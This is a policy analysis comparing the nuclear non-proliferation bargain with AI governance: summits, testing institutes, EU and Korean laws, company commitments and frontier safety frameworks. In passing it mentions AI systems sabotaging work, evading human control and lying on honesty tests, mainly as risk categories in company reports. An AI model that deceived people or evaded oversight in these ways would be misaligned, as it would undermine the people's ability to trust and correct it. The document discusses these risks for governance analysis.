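There is direct evidence that negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty expected benefits to help win agreement. In September 1967 Mexico's delegation, led by Jorge Castañeda, proposed amendments on peaceful uses of nuclear energy, disarmament and other subjects. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr 2018) shows that American and Soviet negotiators supported Mexico's proposals to win over states without nuclear weapons, which feared permanent second-class status.

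The negotiators may have overestimated what they needed to offer. British diplomats paid fairly little attention to peaceful use, and found it much harder to agree on nuclear weapons sharing within NATO and on how far inspections should reach. A country that fears its neighbor's bomb gains from a ban even without an offer of reactors. Because the treaty combined peaceful use with a promise of disarmament, we can't tell from its membership which of the two, if either, persuaded countries to join.

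Getmansky found in *Who Gets What from IOs?* that countries that accepted tougher IAEA inspections were more likely to receive nuclear assistance from the agency, but only if their policy preferences differed from those of the United States. This is roughly what one would expect if countries received aid in exchange for accepting limits, since friendly governments may need less persuasion. It does not prove that those countries would have refused the inspections without aid.

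The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025, *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*). The five states outside it are India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years*). All except South Sudan have nuclear weapons. The treaty's bargain attracted almost every country but failed with several of those that most wanted nuclear weapons.

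Keeping members satisfied has also been difficult. The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports general support for the treaty's aims, including peaceful use, but disputes over the Middle East and Iran's nuclear program. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, had gone through four drafts and joked that the goal was "to make everyone equally unhappy", according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

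In November 2026, Iranian legislators debated leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). The United States wants to stop any Iranian nuclear program, while Iran has long relied on Article IV of the treaty to defend its right to one. A state may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. If Iran left, it would be hard to tell how much the loss of the promised benefit had influenced its decision, because the United States and Israel had also attacked the country in 2026.

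### What the nuclear bargain cost

The safety content of the bargain was weak. A committee that began drafting inspection guidelines in 1970 required states to hand over only the minimum information the IAEA needed. After countries that sold uranium lobbied for it, the committee exempted uranium ore and similar source materials from safeguards. American experts had advised in the 1940s that on-site inspections would not be enough and that violators should face swift punishment, but the United States moved away from that advice in later negotiations. Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran later exposed the gaps, though Davenport allows that these concessions may have been necessary to win support.

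In response to those failures, governments agreed in 1997 on a model for an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more sites. Each state chooses whether to accept it, and several have refused, arguing that the great powers are making access to nuclear technology too burdensome. Developing countries made much the same complaint in the 1950s.

The IAEA's promotional role may also slow its inspectors directly. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, writes that conflicting goals within the agency sometimes delay the adoption of new safeguards tools, and that it is unclear whether technical assistance, preventing diversion or nuclear safety should take priority. This is closer to dilution than the weak guidelines are, because it affects how the agency uses powers that states have already granted.

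A more serious objection is that the benefits themselves spread the danger. The same enrichment plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material, and reactors produce plutonium as a by-product. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) examined technical aid from the IAEA, the most widely available kind of nuclear assistance, and found that states receiving aid on the fuel cycle (making uranium fuel and handling the waste) were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Other researchers found similar links for civilian cooperation agreements and for sensitive technology.

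Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear power programs were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons or, if they did seek them, to succeed. Miller accepts that a power program makes it technically easier to build a bomb, but identifies two political effects that counteract this. Foreign purchases, visible sites and inspections make a secret weapons project easier to detect, and sanctions do more harm to a country once it has a power program to lose. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civilian cooperation may often seriously hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons.

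These findings conflict less than they seem to. Miller studied electricity generation, while Brown and Kaplow's result concerns help with the steps closest to making bomb material. A government that already wanted a bomb would also have reason to ask for that help, so the aid may not have caused the weapons program. Few countries have sought nuclear weapons, so Miller's study could have missed a real effect. Its result also depends on safeguards and sanctions, which Miller attributes largely to governments that feared civilian programs would spread weapons. It therefore does not support supplying reactors without conditions.

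The value of a bargain like this depends on how much it reduces danger, and the number of signatures is a poor guide to that. Suppose each of 60 countries has a 20% chance of building a dangerous weapon, so the expected number that do is 12. A strict treaty attracts ten countries and cuts their chance to 5%, which lowers the expected number to 10.5. A treaty with generous benefits and weaker inspections attracts all 60 but cuts the chance only to 15%, which lowers the expected number to 9, so the generous treaty does better. But if its aid made weapons easier to build and pushed the chance back up to 18%, the expected number would be 10.8, and the strict treaty would do better.

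### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported a similar agency for AI. In *Can a dual mandate be a model*, Law and Ho (2023) examined the IAEA's dual mission to promote and control nuclear technology, and saw familiar hopes and fears in the debate about AI.

The nuclear record suggests that an AI agency should choose carefully which benefits to offer. It could give a poorer country access to a medical model that runs on computers elsewhere, which the provider could cut off if the country broke the rules. Giving away a frontier model's weights would be closer to giving away an enrichment plant, because nobody could take the weights back. The agency should also settle its inspectors' powers before it hands out benefits, because states that already have the benefits have less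 reason to accept tougher inspections. The IAEA, for example, has spent decades asking for inspection access that its founders did not secure.

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, reject the whole comparison because the two technologies are so different. A country that wants a reactor usually needs a foreign supplier, who can insist on inspections in return. Anyone can download some capable AI models for free, so a promise of access gives countries less reason to accept inspections. Copying a model also leaves the original in place, so an inspector cannot detect the copy by checking whether anything is missing, as with nuclear material.

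Röhrlich is less persuaded by another objection, that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI does not. Most nuclear crises were disputes over where that line lay. Governments drew it through years of political and technical negotiation, and they would have to do the same for AI.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits are a closer test, because their hosts broadened the aims from one meeting to the next.

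| Summit | Endorsers of the main text | Stated aim | Most concrete safety result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Next steps for the safe development of frontier AI | An agenda for identifying frontier risks and building policies to meet them |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Companies' pledge to set limits on severe risks |
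| Paris, February 2025 | 61 signatories | Safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI | No new limit on frontier risks |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Sharing AI's benefits widely | A voluntary collection of tools, tests and good practice |

None of the four texts is binding, but governments still named the dangers plainly at Bletchley, which the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes as a meeting about frontier AI. The signatories, including China and the United States, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and assigned developers of unusually powerful systems a particularly strong responsibility for safety testing. The UK government's text also has several benefit clauses, in which governments endorsed "pro-innovation" regulation and welcomed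 policies to help developing countries build AI capacity.

The New Delhi meeting was the first in the series to be held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India organised it around seven themes, one of which was secure and trusted AI. The declaration, as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade (*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026), does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". For most of the themes, governments only "take note" of a voluntary platform, charter or set of principles.

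The longer list of endorsers in New Delhi is weak evidence that the wider agenda won more agreement. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives a total of 88, the embassy's list has 89 names, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* has 91, perhaps because some joined late. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 26 are on the embassy's list, along with 61 that did not attend the first summit. Britain had invited only a small group to Bletchley, so most of the newcomers had never had the chance to refuse a text about safety. They also had little reason to refuse the New Delhi declaration, which required almost nothing of them.

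Wider aims did not always come with weaker safety content. The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusion to its official goals, yet it produced the most specific safety promise of the summit series. In Paris, the wider agenda even reduced support for the text. Britain declined to sign partly because it thought the text did too little about national security, and the United States did not sign either.

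The change of administration explains the American position better than the summit agendas do. The United States signed at Bletchley under President Biden, refused in Paris under President Trump, and signed again in New Delhi, where every initiative was voluntary. The American delegation went to India to promote exports of American AI, and its head, Michael Kratsios, called on other countries to reject global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A government with that policy would have opposed a strong safety text whatever else was on the agenda.

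India's priorities mattered too. The Week describes the host as widening the focus to development and practical uses, which many poorer countries care about more than distant dangers. Politics probably motivated the retreat from safety, and the broad agenda made it easier by making it less conspicuous. If diplomats had met in New Delhi only to discuss frontier risks and agreed on nothing, the failure would have been obvious. With seven themes, they could leave out catastrophic harm and still announce a long list of results.

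### The American institute changes its name

The United States announced its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit and placed it in the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and took on the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. This brought it closer to a dual mandate, although it does not regulate anyone.

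CAISI kept testing models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes its evaluations as concentrating on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. In September 2025, CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The tests addressed both safety, by examining how easily attackers could hijack the models, and commercial questions, by comparing their performance and cost with those of American models. At New Delhi, the White House presented CAISI's work on standards for AI agents, alongside new export financing, as a way to speed up the adoption of American AI.

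It is reasonable for a small testing body to emphasize risks it can demonstrate. But a model's tendency to evade human control is harder to demonstrate than its skill at finding software flaws, so that tendency may receive less attention. This would be dilution if the new aim caused the narrower focus. But the narrower focus could also have come from officials who were sceptical of such risks and would have dropped them even under the old name.

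The loss of compulsory reporting has a clearer cause. In January 2025, months before the institute changed its name, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. Mehta points out that CAISI has no power to require reports of AI incidents or to enforce anything, but the old institute had no such power either. Mehta expects that any future reporting requirement would have to contend with CAISI's emphasis on innovation. This prediction is reasonable but untested.

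### Two laws with both aims

Legislators can impose duties on companies without their consent, but they still need votes and legal authority. The European Union's AI Act shows how the aim of promoting benefits can supply legal authority. Article 1 lists improving the internal market and promoting "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the law's purposes, alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU has no general power to legislate on technological risk. It based the Act mainly on its power to harmonise rules for the internal market, so a law with no market purpose would have needed a different legal basis.

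The Act's wider aims did not prevent it from imposing demanding safety duties. It bans some uses of AI outright, which sets a minimum standard. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, and report serious incidents. Mehta treats these obligations as the main exception to a general lack of formal rules on testing frontier models, though they largely do not cover systems that a company builds only for its own use.

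The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the less comfortable feature because it supervises the developers of general-purpose models and also works to promote AI development and use in Europe. A similar dual mandate troubled the American nuclear regulator before 1974. The office's duties under the AI Act are specific enough for outsiders to check, but it chooses which developers to investigate first and how hard to press them. Its enforcement record is too short to show whether promotion influences those choices.

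South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, joins the two aims even more closely. Its full title covers both developing AI and building trust in it. Under the Act, the science ministry supports research, data centers and training, and also oversees companies' duties, such as labelling AI-generated content and managing the risks of high-impact systems. As passed, the Act capped fines at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised companies a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

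A fine that small would not deter a large developer, so the Korean law looks like better evidence of dilution than the European one. But Korea's legislators wanted a competitive AI industry, and they might have set low fines even if the law had never mentioned benefits. The two laws have similar aims but very different penalties, since the EU can fine companies a percentage of their worldwide turnover. A benefit aim evidently leaves legislators much freedom over how strict to be.

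### A report confined to risks

The Bletchley summit also produced a document focused on risks rather than benefits. Britain commissioned a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to build a shared understanding of what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses, according to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament. It became the International AI Safety Report, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The report acknowledges that AI has benefits but analyses only the risks and ways to manage them, and it does not recommend policies.

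About 30 countries, including China and the United States, nominated experts to advise on the first edition of the report. They did so without being offered technology or investment, which shows that a document about risks alone can attract a broad group if it requires little of them. The report imposes no duties, so a government can support it without changing anything. Their participation is much weaker evidence that countries would accept limits without something in return.

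Even this modest cooperation depended on politics. The United States did not back the second edition, although it endorsed the New Delhi declaration in the same month. This is the best evidence from the AI summits that a text about benefits can keep a reluctant government involved when a text about risks cannot. But the declaration contained no safety duty.

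## What companies did with the benefit items they signed

AI companies have signed benefit clauses too. The White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024, and a code of conduct issued in 2023 by the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, all contain both benefit and safety items. The companies' record on these items is a direct test of whether they complete the easy benefit items to hide their neglect of the harder safety items.

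### Promises that are hard to break

Companies signed the other two documents but not the G7 code. They can instead answer a public questionnaire about how they follow it. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has run the questionnaire since February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

| Document | Benefit wording | A safety item that is easier to check |
|---|---|---|
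| White House commitments | "support research and development of frontier AI systems" that can help with society's greatest challenges | Let only staff who need model weights for their jobs have access to them |
| Seoul commitments | Develop and deploy frontier AI "to help address the world's greatest challenges" | Publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France |
| G7 questionnaire | Describe research or investment "to maximize socio-economic and environmental benefits from AI" | State whether the company has a program to detect insider threats |

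A company can break its benefit promise to the White House only by doing almost nothing. The Seoul wording is looser still, because a developer could argue that selling its ordinary products to hospitals counts as deploying AI to address a great challenge. Companies answer the G7 questionnaire with a description, so a company with little to describe breaks no promise.

Some safety items are just as vague. The White House text commits companies to "advancing privacy" and "protecting children" without specifying how much would be enough. Under the G7 code, developers are asked only to "endeavor to advance research and investment" on safety and related subjects, according to the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024).

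Outsiders can catch a company breaking the more precise safety promises. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, in apparent violation of Google's promises to governments. Google also did not tell Fortune whether British or American government testers had examined the model, although it had given the British testers earlier versions of Gemini. Google had a possible defense, because the Seoul commitments let companies withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets. The benefit item requires no document, so nobody could make a similar accusation about it.

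### How 16 companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own words, and scored each company yes or no on every indicator. A company earned a point only if its own public documents from before the end of 2024 contained enough evidence.

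Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations and agreed on 76% of them. Coin tosses would have matched about half the time, so many of these judgments were difficult. The whole team then settled the disagreements by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

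The benefit commitment has three indicators, and so does the commitment to protect model weights.

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| **Benefits** | |
| Supports research on society's greatest challenges | 9 |
| Supports education and training for students and workers | 8 |
| Helps citizens understand AI | 0 |
| **Security of model weights** | |
| Stores and handles weights securely | 4 |
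| Has a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Limits access to staff who need it | 3 |

Companies earned 17 of the 48 available points for benefits (35%) and 8 of 48 for security (17%). Eleven companies earned no security points.

The paper also gives a second security average, 22.9%, almost certainly because its text and charts score Palantir, a data analysis company, differently. The text lists Palantir among the 11 companies with no points, but the charts give it all three, which would raise the total to 11 of 48 points. The table above follows the text, which also says that no company received full marks for security.

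Companies averaged 35% on benefits, a poor score for work that is supposed to be easy publicity. Red-teaming also averaged 35%, and only the commitments on security and on rewarding outsiders who report flaws scored lower.

Strict scoring explains part of this. Amazon sells AI services to businesses that develop drugs and manage energy use, but Wang and colleagues gave it no research point because those services are commercial. Anthropic got no education point for its courses on using its model Claude because they were not aimed at students, workers or the wider public. Adobe got the education point for an initiative to teach 30 million people AI literacy, content creation and digital marketing by 2030.

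The study found no adequate evidence that any company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI's "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact", the part of the benefit commitment that would most help the public judge AI's risks. Anthropic helped run a process in which about 1,000 Americans contributed to a set of principles for an AI system, but the company earned no point because the process collected people's opinions and did not explain the technology to them. The two education indicators overlap, since a free course for workers may also help them as citizens. Still, companies have a commercial reason to train people to use AI and much less reason to teach them about its limitations.

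### Does the pattern look like cover?

Counting any point as evidence of some work, the companies fall into four groups:

| | Some security evidence | No security evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Some benefit evidence** | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Adobe, IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI |
| **No benefit evidence** | Anthropic | Apple, Cohere, Inflection, Stability AI |

The seven companies in the top right have the lopsided record we would expect if they were using the benefit items as cover. But some signatories largely do not develop models, and Wang and colleagues consider the security commitment a poor fit for them. A company with few model weights worth stealing may neglect to guard them without trying to hide anything.

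Companies' records on the other safety commitments suggest that they were not using benefit work as cover for neglecting safety. The six companies that met two benefit indicators met an average of about 18 of the 27 remaining indicators, while the other ten averaged about 13. If benefit work had crowded out safety work, the first group should have done worse. This does not prove that benefit work helps safety, because large companies probably do more of everything and publish more about it. Anthropic is an exception to the pattern, with full marks for red-teaming, information sharing, public reporting and rewarding outside reports of flaws, but none for benefits.

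The gap between benefits and security could also come entirely from what companies choose to publish. They like to advertise charitable projects, but describing their defences in detail might help a thief. Suppose half of all companies do each kind of work, and they publish good evidence of benefit work 70% of the time but of security work only 30% of the time. The study would then find benefit work at 35% of companies and security work at 15%, close to the actual averages of 35% and 17%, even though the same number of companies do each.

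A lack of published evidence is therefore a weaker sign of inaction on security than on benefits. In the same example, the chance that a company was doing work it had published nothing about would be 23% for benefits and 41% for security. The need for secrecy only partly excuses publishing nothing about security. At least one company met each security indicator, so others could probably reveal more without endangering their model weights.

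Public documents also cannot show whether a company did its benefit work to distract from weak safety work. Some companies used a simpler way to make their safety record look better, describing the safety work itself generously without needing to mention benefits. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information with other companies and governments by publishing documents about its models, which everyone could already read. Salesforce took credit for a program that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems.

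### What companies told the OECD

In April 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each filed a *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* by answering the OECD's questionnaire. Four of its 39 questions are about benefits, and almost all the others are about risks and how the company manages them. The OECD publishes the answers without verifying them. It published newer reports from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on October 2, 2026, so the 2025 answers show how the companies first handled these questions and may not describe their current work.

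Answers on benefits would take up about 10% of a company's report if every question got equal space. They took up roughly that much of OpenAI's report and only about 3% of Microsoft's, so neither company's discussion of benefits obscured its answers on risks. The length of Anthropic's answers is not very informative, because on both subjects it mostly referred readers to the Transparency Hub on its website.

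OpenAI names many projects in its answers on benefits. One partner, Digital Green, was working with India's agriculture ministry to bring an AI farming adviser to 12 states. Another, Kytabu, was testing a learning app in ten Kenyan schools and hoped to reach all 33,000 in the country. OpenAI was also giving money, technical advice and free use of its models to eight nonprofits in Asia and Africa. Some of its answers on risks are similarly detailed. For example, OpenAI asked more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, to look for dangerous behaviour in its GPT-4o model before releasing it.

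Microsoft wrote much more about risks, but its benefit answers contain more impressive numbers. It reported training 14.1 million people in digital and AI skills and providing $4.7 billion in grants, discounted software and services over the past year. The $4.7 billion figure does not separate gifts from discounts, which can also be a way to win customers. Microsoft had also set a target of bringing internet access to 250 million people by 2025, and had reached 96 million, or 38%, by the time of the report. Internet access is not an AI benefit in itself, but the target's number and date let outsiders see how far the company had fallen behind, which the benefit items in the three pledges do not allow.

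Microsoft's risk answers mostly describe procedures, such as having a team independent of its product groups attack its riskiest systems. Microsoft also promised to pause development and deployment if it found a severe risk it could not sufficiently reduce, and its benefit answers contain no equivalent promise. Google likewise described a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

The number of people trained and the number of testers don't measure what the public most needs to know, which is how many people found the training useful and how many dangers the testers missed. But a total of 14.1 million people trained is a visible result, and according to Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, results of that kind draw effort away from safety.

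Microsoft came closest to using benefits to obscure risks. When asked about reducing AI's social and environmental risks, it began with AI tools that design new materials and forecast the weather. It later described measures that address AI's environmental impact, such as low-carbon building materials for data centers and an agreement to add 10.5 gigawatts of renewable energy to the grid. Because Microsoft did eventually answer the question, this order is weak evidence that it was trying to hide anything.

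Anthropic did the opposite, answering a question about benefits with what is mainly safety work. Asked in the questionnaire whether it prioritised projects that support the UN's development goals, it pointed to its method for aligning its models with human values.

The two categories also overlap. Anthropic gave the same answer to the questions about reducing social and environmental risks and about increasing benefits, and OpenAI began its answer on benefits by referring back to its answer on risks. Both companies described research on how AI affects the economy, which could help governments protect workers as well as promote growth. An auditor checking whether benefit work was displacing safety work would have to decide whether to count this research as benefit work or safety work.

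Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) found that the questionnaire's flexibility had attracted a varied group of organisations but made their answers hard to compare. The OECD introduced a revised version in May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), the new version distinguishes companies that develop models from those that build applications or use other companies' systems, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its work. This should reduce the problem that Wang and colleagues found in the White House commitments, which imposed the same duties on very different companies.

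The revision does not make the benefit work more demanding. An action plan from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists all four companies among the leaders of an effort to share examples "on websites, etc." of AI addressing global challenges. Companies could do this with material from their marketing departments.

### A pact about controls

Mascellino describes four layers of control in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, and none of them requires a company to deliver benefits.

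The government has since set deadlines for these promises. Reuters (2026) reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Outsiders can easily check whether a company hired an auditor on time, but they will find it harder to judge the auditor's quality. The companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. A company could meet the December deadline and still give its auditor too little access to find serious problems.

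The accord suggests that companies will accept safety controls that include no duty to provide benefits. This would be more surprising for a treaty like the one on nuclear weapons, which promised benefits to the states that accepted limits. The benefit items in company pledges commit the signatories to providing benefits to others. Such an item may make a pledge more attractive to the government or the public, but it gives a company little reason to sign. The companies that signed the accord had other reasons, including the hope of avoiding stricter laws.

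A pledge can include benefits and still contain checkable safety duties. The Seoul commitments had both a vague benefit item and a deadline for publishing safety frameworks. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence needed to prove a company met it, fit the company's role, and require public progress reports. Drafters could apply the same advice to benefits. For example, a developer could promise to give 20 public hospitals free use of a diagnostic model by a certain date and to publish the effect on patients, so that the public could check whether it kept the promise.

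However, making only the benefit item precise would be a mistake, because managers would then have a reason to move staff from security work to hospital projects. The safety items need to be precise enough that a company can fail them at least as easily as the benefit item.

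## How company safety frameworks weigh benefits against risks

Companies that signed benefit commitments agreed to do extra work, such as training workers or supporting research. Benefits can have a stronger role in companies' own safety frameworks, where they can help determine whether a company may proceed with a dangerous model. Anthropic openly gives benefits this role. In early 2026, according to GovAI, no other frontier developer gave structured explanations for its decisions to proceed.

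### Anthropic's procedure

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic states an aim to ensure that, for the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". The aim dates from a complete rewrite in February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company applies it in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months:

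1. Staff experts study at least four dangers: familiar chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and AI that automates research. They assess the risk that remains after safeguards, for each danger and overall.
2. They write a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether, and why, the company believes that benefits justify the risks.
3. They add further analysis if AI systems like Anthropic's pose a high risk across the industry and the company defends going ahead partly on grounds of marginal risk, meaning the risk its own models add to what others already offer. They must then compare Anthropic with its competitors, describe any benefits of keeping its models or building stronger ones, and report what the company has done to warn the public and seek regulation.
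4. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments.
5. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its mission. If marginal risk played a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves.

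The extra approval is useful because any developer can argue that its competitors would cause the same harm anyway. But if the two executives do not rely heavily on marginal risk, they can accept a risk because of the benefits without a vote by the board or the Trust.

Anthropic also does not have to weigh benefits against risks before a release. When it deploys a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, it promises to publish an analysis of that model's risks, but it can leave the benefits until the next Risk Report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, considers it an advantage that the report does not block releases. Staff may well write more frankly if a worrying finding cannot delay a colleague's launch, but this also makes the report a weak check on launches.

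### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Anthropic has kept some fixed commitments, including a promise to maintain at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. These protections include filters on dangerous answers and controls against the theft of model weights. Because the promise sets a minimum for safeguards rather than a limit on risk, Anthropic could keep it while the danger grew if attackers got better at evading the filters.

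Anthropic also promises to delay its "highly capable" models in certain circumstances. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or if it helps to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of all competitors | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
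| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Anthropic has no clear lead, and a competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

One careless competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from its promise, unless Anthropic is well ahead. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Evidently a company can pause without a fixed rule, though it can then end the pause whenever it likes.

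Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework promised to keep risks below acceptable levels, but GovAI found an exception in a footnote. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor heading for imminent catastrophe. The next version broadened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

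In 2026, Anthropic mainly changed its starting point. Previously, it began with strong future safeguards and could retreat from them if competitors did less. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises more only if competitors do more or it has a clear lead. For example, protection against theft by hostile states has become a recommendation to the whole industry.

### Limits at other companies

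Other developers relied more on limits in the frameworks they published in 2025. In version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached a "critical" level of risk. It would hold back a "high" risk model until safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate", and it would consider benefits alongside the risks that remained. This approach resembles a safety floor, where a model must meet a minimum standard of safety before its benefits are weighed against its remaining risks.

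Meta's limit on critical-level models depended on marginal risk, although it looked absolute. A model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack. If a competitor released an equally dangerous model, Meta's would no longer be unique and could drop below the critical level without becoming any safer.

OpenAI had a similar exception. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework required adequate safeguards before OpenAI deployed a model with "high" capability, and even while it was developing one with "critical" capability. OpenAI could relax these requirements if a competitor released a comparable model without similar safeguards, but it would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind likewise warned in its framework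 that it might not follow its protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones.

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI set numerical limits, including one that allowed it to deploy a model that lied less than half the time on the MASK honesty test. Anyone who can run the test can check whether a model meets that limit, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, and the score does not measure how likely the model is to cause a disaster.

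The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A developer that signs may proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks to be acceptable. But each developer writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, subject to a safety margin, so two signatories could accept very different risks.

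Anthropic is therefore unusual in how prominently it weighs benefits. Like Meta and OpenAI, it could lower the safety standards it has promised if a competitor acts recklessly.

### What Anthropic counts as a benefit

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes about four of its roughly 100 pages to benefits. Anthropic attributes these benefits to its position among the leading developers, which it says lets it put extra effort into valuable uses of AI such as medicine and education, make safety practices cheap enough for other companies to copy, and inform governments and the public about what its models do.

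Few of these claims include numbers. Nonprofits get discounts of 70–75%, and more than 10,000 scientists used a set of Anthropic's research tools in four weeks, but neither figure measures how much anyone benefited. Readers cannot reproduce Anthropic's comparison of benefits and risks because the company puts no overall value on the benefits and describes most of the risks in words such as "very low".

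Two of the three kinds of benefit are safety work, so the comparison is largely between the risk Anthropic's models add and the risk its research and advice remove. Medical and scientific gains play a smaller part.

Anthropic avoids one way of overstating a model's net benefit by counting only the benefits that the rest of the industry doesn't already provide. Suppose a model brings benefits of 100 and harms of 50, but a competitor's model would bring 90 of those benefits and 45 of those harms anyway. The new model adds a benefit of 10 and a harm of 5, for a net gain of 5. If a company instead subtracted only the added harm from the total benefit, it would claim a net gain of 95.

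Anthropic's comparison of benefits and harms covers the company as a whole. In February, it concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept the company in a position to do useful things. Suppose a company's models together bring benefits of 100 and harms of 30, and one model accounts for 2 of the benefits and 15 of the harms. The company passes with a net gain of 70, although dropping that model would raise the gain to 83.

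Judging the company as a whole also means counting its commercial success, indirectly, as a benefit. Anthropic does not list its profits as a benefit, but it expects the benefits to come from its position among the leaders, which it could hardly keep without revenue. Any profitable release therefore helps to preserve that position. An FDA reviewer, by contrast, does not count the manufacturer's survival in a drug's favor. Anthropic does say that there are limits to what it would do to keep its position.

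By August the risks had grown. The table compares the February ratings with the new ones, as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Familiar chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
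| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Do benefits justify the risks? | Yes | Yes |

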